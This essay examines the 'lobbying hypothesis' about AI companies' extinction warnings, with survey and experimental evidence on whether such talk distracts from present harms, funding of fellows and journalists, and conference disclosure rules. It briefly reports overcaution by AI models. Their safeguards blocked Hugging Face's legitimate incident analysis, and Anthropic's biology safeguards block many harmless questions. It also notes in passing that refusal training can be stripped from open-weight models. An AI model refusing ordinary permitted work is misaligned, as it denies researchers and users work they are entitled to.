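The best-known version of the lobbying hypothesis came from David Sacks in October 2025. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes his charge that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had written an essay comparing AI to something people grow rather than make, and do not fully understand. A month earlier, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had told a Washington conference that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Mint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Warning policymakers is consistent with lobbying, but they are also the people to warn if the danger is real.

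About two weeks before Sacks's attack, California enacted SB 53, which Anthropic supported. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Amodei replied to Sacks that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He has since said that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than California passed.

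This is a good answer about start-ups but a less complete one about large rivals, because a law that requires safety reports costs least to a company that already writes them. The sums are probably too small to matter, though. Alexander has estimated that safety rules would add at most 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. For a $1 billion training run, that is $10 million to $20 million, which Google or Meta could easily afford. The same $20 million would double the cost of a $20 million training run, so whether a law shuts out competitors depends mainly on whether it exempts small ones.

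Albergotti, who has reported on companies for many years, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks their sincerity makes the company more harmful. Shapira argues that if people so worried about AI are willing to build it, everyone else will conclude that building it must be acceptable.

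### What the companies asked legislators to do

OpenAI has both called for regulation and opposed it, so neither worry about catastrophe nor a wish for regulation on its own explains its record. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, and said that it preferred federal law. Anthropic criticised the bill, obtained amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. A company that wanted any regulation as a barrier to competitors would have welcomed SB 1047. OpenAI's opposition is still consistent with the idea that companies want rules they can shape themselves.

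Anthropic's record became less consistent in 2026. In June Amodei publicly called for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. The company later shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin argued that the draft also made it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given the state laws it would have replaced. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

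The draft shows the clearest gap between a company's warnings and its lobbying, but it doesn't fit Sacks's theory well. It would have replaced the laws of many states with one federal standard, which would have helped every large AI company, including Anthropic's rivals. This looks more like an industry limiting regulation than one company using regulation against the others.

The lobbying hypothesis fits best where the companies discuss Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning US policymakers about these models. A September report by Mozilla put them only about four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, and they are much cheaper. Here the audience, the timing and the probable victims of new rules are all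 what we would expect from a company protecting its market. Anthropic also supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. (Accounts of OpenAI's position on those restrictions conflict. Tom's Hardware says that OpenAI reportedly supports a new push for them in Congress, while Mowshowitz writes that it is withdrawing its support.)

Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He thinks these views are also commercially useful, because the companies have little else to protect them from cheaper competitors, and he warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, also sees both real worry and commercial anxiety in the calls for a slower pace, and finds the timing "very suspicious".

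Both sides of the dispute over open-weight models have real safety arguments. Anyone can remove the training that makes such a model refuse dangerous requests, and no company can recall the model once it is released. But when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A ban on open-weight models would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used to contain OpenAI's agents.

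The details of a slowdown would also determine who benefits. The leading companies would lose if only they slowed down, because cheaper rivals could close a four-month gap within months, but they would keep their advantage if everyone had to slow down. European officials have already invited the companies to help design a slowdown. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that in September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to control the pace.

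*Law Proofing the Future* explains why regulators of AI are easy to capture. The technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Scholars who have studied the question mostly fear that the companies will get too little regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites two examples. In a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided rules. A 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge examines how companies use "AI safety" against regulatory oversight. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, including the one where Altman proposed licences, to see which ideas about AI dominated. Interviews and transcripts can show which ideas the industry favours, but not whether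 a warning of catastrophe won any company a useful law.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe*, the researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who want regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe had not thought much about how regulatory capture could defeat their purpose.

### Are independent experts equally worried?

Alexander considers all these commercial explanations "clearly false". His first argument is that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those who have them, which we would not expect if the companies had invented the danger.

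He relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Most of the 1,580 researchers who took part were academics, according to Alexander. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". SMARTmania reports that the 1,489 answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. In 2023, answers to a question with the same wording had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The rise in the median may exaggerate the change in opinion, because people tend to choose round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%.

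The survey does not show that researchers see a 10% chance of everyone dying, because the question's wording means that someone who expects AI systems to take permanent control but leave everyone alive should also give a high number. Other wordings produced similar results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

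Only about a tenth of the people invited to the 2024 survey responded. On the extreme assumption that everyone who ignored it thought the danger negligible, the share of all invited researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would drop from over half to about 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to reject that assumption. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of superhuman AI gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else, 5%, so the result did not come from people already committed to worrying about AI.

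AI Impacts has connections to the AI safety community, and some readers suspect it of skewing its results to please its funders. It replies that money for such work is easy to find, so it has no need to please anyone. This is a fair answer to that charge. But if donors readily fund surveys about extinction, those surveys will outnumber surveys about other risks, which is how industrial selection would work.

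The survey supports a weaker claim than Alexander's. In 2023 the median was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers, so concern was not confined to companies, but the two groups may not have been equally worried. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in late summer 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may be better informed or more inclined to believe in their product, but the 25 interviews cannot show which explains the difference.

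Some well-qualified outsiders reject the warnings. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can test them. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a second doctorate in biology, thinks people greatly underestimate how hard it is to make a working virus. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is often cited, but it concerns a different danger. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but it counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

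Alexander also uses "independent" loosely for some of his experts. He writes that Geoffrey Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Christiano is a former colleague and housemate of Amodei's. Company staff and academics also write together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Hilary Greaves are also co-authors, and Greaves helped to formulate strong longtermism.

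Even so, it is hard to believe that over a thousand researchers with nothing to sell got this fear from company publicity, especially those who had hardly thought about the danger. The argument succeeds against the claim that the companies invented the danger.

### Views that came before the companies

Alexander also points out that the leaders gave these warnings before they had companies to promote. In 2013, when he was not working in technology, Amodei took part in a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a disaster. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and later agreed to donate $10 million to AI safety research. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

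This is strong evidence that they did not invent their fears to sell chatbots. But investors may still have selected for those fears: if they found that warnings of catastrophe helped sell AI, they could have backed founders who already believed them.

Altman's early statement is also less innocent than Alexander suggests. He called for regulation that would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Most founders think of themselves as the good guys, so Altman could have believed what he said and still favoured rules that would help his own company.

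Sincere and commercial motives can coexist in one organisation, as they did at OpenAI when Amodei worked there. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, then a senior executive and now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the plan would help OpenAI raise money and win. Similarly, a company may publicise an employee's sincere warning only because an executive finds it commercially useful.

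### Would the plot be foolish?

Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in the autumn of 2026 support him. Mowshowitz recounts in another issue of thezvi that federal and Californian officials were investigating AI companies and a non-profit was suing OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligent systems altogether. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A company that wanted a mild law to protect its market would take a great risk by frightening the public this much.

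The political risk of such warnings looked much smaller in 2023, when Altman and Anthropic's Daniela Amodei signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*). Few politicians were then proposing to stop the companies, and many wanted their advice, so warning of catastrophe may have looked like a clever strategy at the time, even if it seems foolish in hindsight.

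### A real fear, used selectively

Alexander's arguments mostly concern whether the leaders believe what they say. Von Thun agrees that they do, but he charges that companies choose which of their beliefs to publicise, when and to whom, and which remedy to propose. Suppose an executive fears that both his own company's next model and Chinese models are unsafe, but mentions only the Chinese models to Congress. He has not lied, he may have held both fears since 2013, and independent experts may share them, so all of Alexander's evidence would look the same as if the executive had mentioned both.

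Detecting selective use of warnings requires looking at what a company leaves out. Mowshowitz reports that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their current employees from speaking publicly about extinction. He takes this as proof that the warnings are not marketing, since a company that used them to advertise would want its employees to repeat them. This is evidence against a simple campaign to spread alarm, but a company that wanted to use warnings selectively would also want to control who gave them. Some employees speak anyway. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

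The policies a company supports are probably the best evidence of whether its warnings of catastrophe serve its commercial interests. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone might support banning Chinese models, licensing American ones or stopping development altogether. If a company's fears regularly lead it to policies that spare the company, commercial interests are probably influencing its choice. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence against such influence, while its draft federal bill is evidence for it.

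### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The warning that attracted most attention in 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving the industry. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote on X that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He said this was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post). If he is right, the companies understate their leaders' fears in public, whereas we would expect them to exaggerate those fears if they were using them to advertise the power of their technology.

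Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares. He told Axios for *Scoop* that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars, but nobody has published the amount.

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford political scientist asked him why, he replied, "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV. He has not disclosed what the shares are worth. They give him a conflict of interest, but it doesn't seem to explain his warning. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of recklessness, and if people believe him, both companies will probably face stricter rules and lose value. If he had kept quiet for two more months, he would also have owned stock in Anthropic.

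His resignation is good evidence that at least one insider believed the warnings, but much weaker evidence of why companies give them. Coxon offered another commercial explanation, that the companies voice insincere support for slowing down to appease employees who might otherwise leave in large numbers. AI researchers are scarce and many are worried, so a company that dismissed their fears would find it harder to hire. Under this explanation, companies direct the warnings partly at their own staff.

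### Does fear sell?

The advertising hypothesis assumes that warnings raise sales, investment or share prices, but no published study seems to have tested this. Anthropic has warned more than most companies and has grown extremely fast, but its models have also improved just as quickly, which could explain the growth.

The clearest evidence concerns Anthropic's first investors. Two of them, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were already spending heavily on AI safety. Fear of AI therefore helped Anthropic raise money, but from people who already shared the fear, not from people who were impressed by how powerful the product sounded. This doesn't show that the same warnings would persuade pension funds to invest or banks to buy a chatbot.

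Caution sometimes loses AI companies business with ordinary customers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. But this evidence concerns restrictions, and customers who dislike those may still be impressed by the warnings behind them.

Economists could test the claim without knowing anybody's motives. Coxon's resignation surprised investors, so economists could check whether shares in listed AI companies rose or fell relative to the rest of the market in the hours that followed, and repeat this for other unexpected warnings. To measure the effect on sales, they could show business customers identical descriptions of an AI product, add a warning about catastrophe to half the descriptions at random, and compare how much each group would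 pay.

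## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Even a sincere warning about extinction could do damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. The public might worry less about these harms, lawmakers might spend less time on them, or funders might pay for less research on them. Any of these effects can happen without the others. A voter can fear both extinction and biased hiring software, but a Senate committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has a limited budget.

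Blaming talk of extinction for any neglect of present harms also requires ruling out other causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers the claim that this talk distracts people by bringing hype and investment to AI. It suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment and that fear of extinction grew as AI development sped up.

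### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested how talk of extinction affects public concern. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

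In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

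The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-values are corrected for multiple testing because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
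| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these changes suggests distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate risks would be smaller, though the result just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Study 3 did not repeat this result. Its effect, calculated from the published figures, could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points out of ten to a rise of about 0.4. The two studies' results differ by more than chance would usually produce. This may be because half of Study 2's participants were British, or because they rated one statement about each kind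 of risk while Study 3's participants rated several. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be small even if it were real.

In Study 3, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

### What five headlines cannot show

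The participants read their headlines once, but any real distraction would build up over years. They could also rate every danger as serious. The earlier studies included a ranking, which forces people to choose, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

A bigger difficulty is that the control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper story about extinction takes space that an editor could have given to something else. The experiment is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people forget about bias, but it cannot show what they would have learned about bias if editors had chosen other stories.

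Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result as evidence that such discussion does not distract individuals, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

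Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. The closest study is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They conclude that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They say this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in the story. Most of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger rules, so they had a practical reason to find out which message works, but they may also have preferred one from the start.

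Evidence about news coverage is thinner. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines to support the claim that alarmist stories about AI often discuss existential risk. To show crowding out, researchers would also need evidence that stories about discrimination or surveillance became rarer, or increased more slowly than they otherwise would have.

Polls at least show that fear of extinction has not replaced concern about present harms among Americans. In a 2026 Politico poll, 63% said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). In an NBC exit poll that November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

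### Fellows in Congress

Lawmakers' time is more limited than voters' concern, and donors pay for some of the people who help fill that time. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work for a year or two in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, set up the fellowship and gave it almost $3 million for its first class in 2022.

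In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarises the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to help him prepare AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a related area. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had helped draft a plan for licensing AI companies, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

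The arrangement is legal and fairly common. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay such salaries, and TechCongress, a similar programme modelled on an older one for health professionals, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who want particular policy outcomes. Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training. They and the offices then choose each other and agree on the work. Some fellows had studied how to audit AI tools for equity, and one had helped run the federal programme of free COVID tests.

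Zwetsloot's reply addresses what fellows are told, but not selection. A programme that attracts people who already fear a catastrophe can change what Congress hears without telling anyone what to think. But the fellows don't seem to be uniform. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reports that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

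The same article looks for influence in export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 that would have given American customers priority over foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. National security hawks also wanted such controls. That December, the Trump administration instead loosened them, agreeing to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers.

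### RAND and the missing lobbyists

Open Philanthropy also gave more than $15 million in 2023 to the RAND Corporation, an influential think tank, for work on AI and biosecurity. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from late that year, reports that RAND then played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that its analyses had informed the order. Even if RAND helped to put catastrophic risk into the order, the order still covered present harms. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but it also told agencies to address discrimination, privacy and the effects on workers.

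The best evidence for the critics comes from lawmakers' accounts of who visits them. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who has been active on AI, told Politico that he believed the people who warned him about existential threats were sincere, but he wondered why "very few" came to ask him to regulate biased facial recognition. An anonymous researcher said that officials were starting to take existential risk for granted because they heard about it constantly.

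Lieu's remark shows an imbalance, but groups that campaign on bias may have been just as scarce before Open Philanthropy's money arrived. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". That could mean that one side crowded out the other, or that hardly anyone was funding the other side.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that a focus on catastrophic risks was not "a dismissal of all other research". Samuel Hammond, an economist whom Politico describes as an ally of the movement, said that Washington could and should deal with both present and catastrophic risks, but he also called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from efforts to regulate AI. If many AI safety advisers share his view, critics have reason to worry about who advises Congress.

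### The Tarbell fellowships

Donors concerned about AI also pay journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which runs Transformer, places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. Its fellowship grew from seven people in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among the center's donors.

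*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes how the arrangement became controversial in late 2025. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was sending legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors, appeared in the story. NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell replied that it never directs its fellows' coverage, and pointed out that OpenAI had not disputed the facts. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in editorial decisions. People at several host outlets confirmed that their own editors supervise the fellows.

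Tani thinks some of the fellows' work is valuable but advises editors to think twice about reporters paid by a group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, briefly took a fellow and published none of their work. The story that caused the trouble was about a company's treatment of its critics, which is a present problem, so it is a poor example of extinction crowding out other subjects. Comparing the fellows' stories with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets would be more informative.

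### Donors on other sides

Companies and investors who want lighter regulation also fund voices in this debate, and often spend more. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) names the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reports that the two companies have funded local newspapers' use of AI. OpenAI also supports the teaching of journalism.

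| Who pays | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | RAND's work on AI and biosecurity | More than $15 million in 2023 |
| Good Ventures | The Horizon Institute | $11.8 million in 2023 |
| Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and others | Leading the Future | $50 million, with up to $125 million in planned spending |
| Meta | Two groups active in state elections | $65 million |
| Anthropic | Public First, a super PAC for stricter rules | $20 million pledged |
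| OpenAI and Microsoft | AI projects at local newspapers | $10 million |

These sums are not directly comparable, since an advert reaches millions of voters while a fellow may help to draft a bill. But they show that lawmakers can ignore both extinction and bias instead of choosing between them. Leading the Future's adverts are mostly about subjects other than AI, such as immigration, so voters learn nothing about either danger from them.

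### What legislators did

The plan that Schumer and his three colleagues published in May 2024 covered work, elections and privacy as well as catastrophe. These senators had hosted the fellows, so if the fellows had captured Congress's agenda, the plan should have focused on catastrophe.

Since 2023, legislators have kept passing laws on AI's present harms while also addressing catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI used in hiring, credit and policing, and adds duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, while California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophes. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and the US Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including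 images made with AI. These examples are not a full count, and legislators might have passed stronger laws on present harms if they had heard less about extinction.

Congress's plans for 2027 are similarly mixed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen House members from both parties. It also reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, intend to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance.

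### Research money

Spending on AI safety research has grown. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI, a total that includes policy work, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). There seems to be no comparable total for research on ethics or fairness, so nobody can say with confidence whether that spending has grown more slowly or shrunk.

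The US National Science Foundation ran two directly comparable programmes, a $20 million one on fairness in AI with Amazon and a later one of the same size on safety with Open Philanthropy. Roytburg and Miller found that conferences published nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers between 2020 and 2025. These figures don't suggest that ethics research collapsed, but they can't show how much of it there would have been without the donors to safety.

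Whether the donors' money crowded out ethics research depends on what they would otherwise have funded. Moskovitz and Tuna also fund work on global health and farm animals, and would probably have given the money to those causes rather than to research on algorithmic bias. Their AI safety grants may therefore have displaced some spending on malaria nets but little research on discrimination.

Public money is different, because one budget may have to cover both extinction risk and present harms. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That decision clearly set a present harm aside, but the government's stated reason was security, including cyberattacks and crime, and crime is also a present harm. A House of Lords committee had warned against letting apocalyptic fears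 distract policymakers from nearer dangers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The most direct testimony that a donor displaced other research comes from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher. She told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to concentrate on catastrophic biological risks, even at the expense of other topics, to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale threats long predated its first grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study existential risks. The second point does not fully address her claim, since a pandemic can be catastrophic without threatening human existence. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records of which projects the centre dropped.

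### Does one worry feed another?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argues that people who become alarmed about one danger from AI usually become more alarmed about the others. The experiments give this some support. In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, about two thirds as much as they raised belief that it could cause existential harms. The effect in Study 3 was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Alarm about extinction therefore seems more likely to raise concern about present harms than to lower it, but only slightly.

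The political evidence is harder to interpret. Interest in extinction, jobs, surveillance and data centres all rose in the years after ChatGPT appeared. Concern about one may have increased concern about the others, or all may have risen because AI became more powerful and more common. Alarm about extinction can also give opponents a way to attack other criticism of AI. Forlini describes how Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism in September 2026 to discredit wider anxiety about AI, with the Department of War posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". If voters had come to associate all criticism of AI with one unpopular movement, campaigners against biased software would have suffered too. So far the attacks don't seem to have worked, since public hostility to AI has apparently grown.

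A federal law on catastrophic risk could still weaken protection against present harms by overriding state laws, as Anthropic's 2026 draft bill might have done. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only less strict state laws. The bill would also require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. An audit requirement like this has little in common with a state ban on biased hiring software, so courts might struggle to decide which is stricter.

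## What disclosure rules exist and what they achieve

Several of the disputes described so far began with an undisclosed tie, such as OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath or the NBC reporter's Tarbell fellowship. The usual remedy is disclosure, which takes little effort and doesn't prohibit any ties. But AI conferences differ in what they require authors to disclose, there is little sign that anyone checks the disclosures, and an honest author can follow the rules and still leave out ties that readers would want to know about.

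### What AI conferences require

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS has one of the more detailed disclosure rules. If a paper is accepted, NeurIPS (2026) requires its authors to list all outside support for the work in the 36 months before submission, including computing power, data processing and programming help. They must list grants from charities as well as companies. They must also list other financial relationships from the same period that might seem to have influenced the paper, however small the sum. The examples in NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* include sabbaticals at companies, lecture fees, travel support and donated hardware.

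This statement appears only in the final version of a paper. NeurIPS hides authors' identities from reviewers, and thanking Google for a grant could reveal who an author is, so reviewers judge the work without knowing who paid for it. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, partly solves this problem. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, authors disclose conflicts of interest at submission, but only to the programme chairs and an integrity chair, who can pass on limited details if reviewers need them. The published paper then includes a short summary. ICML sets no time limit or minimum sum, and leaves authors to decide which conflicts "could reasonably be perceived to influence the submission".

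FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has the least strict disclosure rules of the three, although its authors often criticise technology companies. Under the guide for its 2027 meeting (ACM FAccT, 2026), authors "may include" a statement of funding and outside interests. They must, however, state whether they used generative AI in writing the paper, and the organisers can reject a paper without review if this statement is missing. The guide therefore requires an author to disclose that she used ChatGPT to correct her grammar, but not that OpenAI paid her. FAccT belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose code of ethics also applies, but the code's principles, such as being honest and trustworthy, are too general to settle whether a summer job at Google counts as an interest to disclose.

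| Conference | Ties to disclose | Period | Who knows before acceptance | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Support for the work and other relevant financial relationships | 3 years | Nobody | Yes |
| ICML 2026 | Financial or other substantive conflicts | Not stated | Programme and integrity chairs | Yes |
| FAccT 2027 | Funding, second affiliations and outside interests | Not stated | Nobody | No |

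The conferences that publish most research on language have required even less disclosure. Bosten and Kleinberg pointed out in 2025 that the Association for Computational Linguistics did not require a conflict of interest statement, although many of its authors have to provide one when they publish in journals. Bosten and Kleinberg proposed adding a simple statement or checkbox at submission.

If authors break its code of ethics, NeurIPS can revoke their paper's publication and inform their universities. ICML forbids knowingly inaccurate statements and keeps a list of offenders that it may share with other conferences and journals. But neither conference's disclosure rule provides for checking a statement against the author's CV or sets a penalty for an incomplete one.

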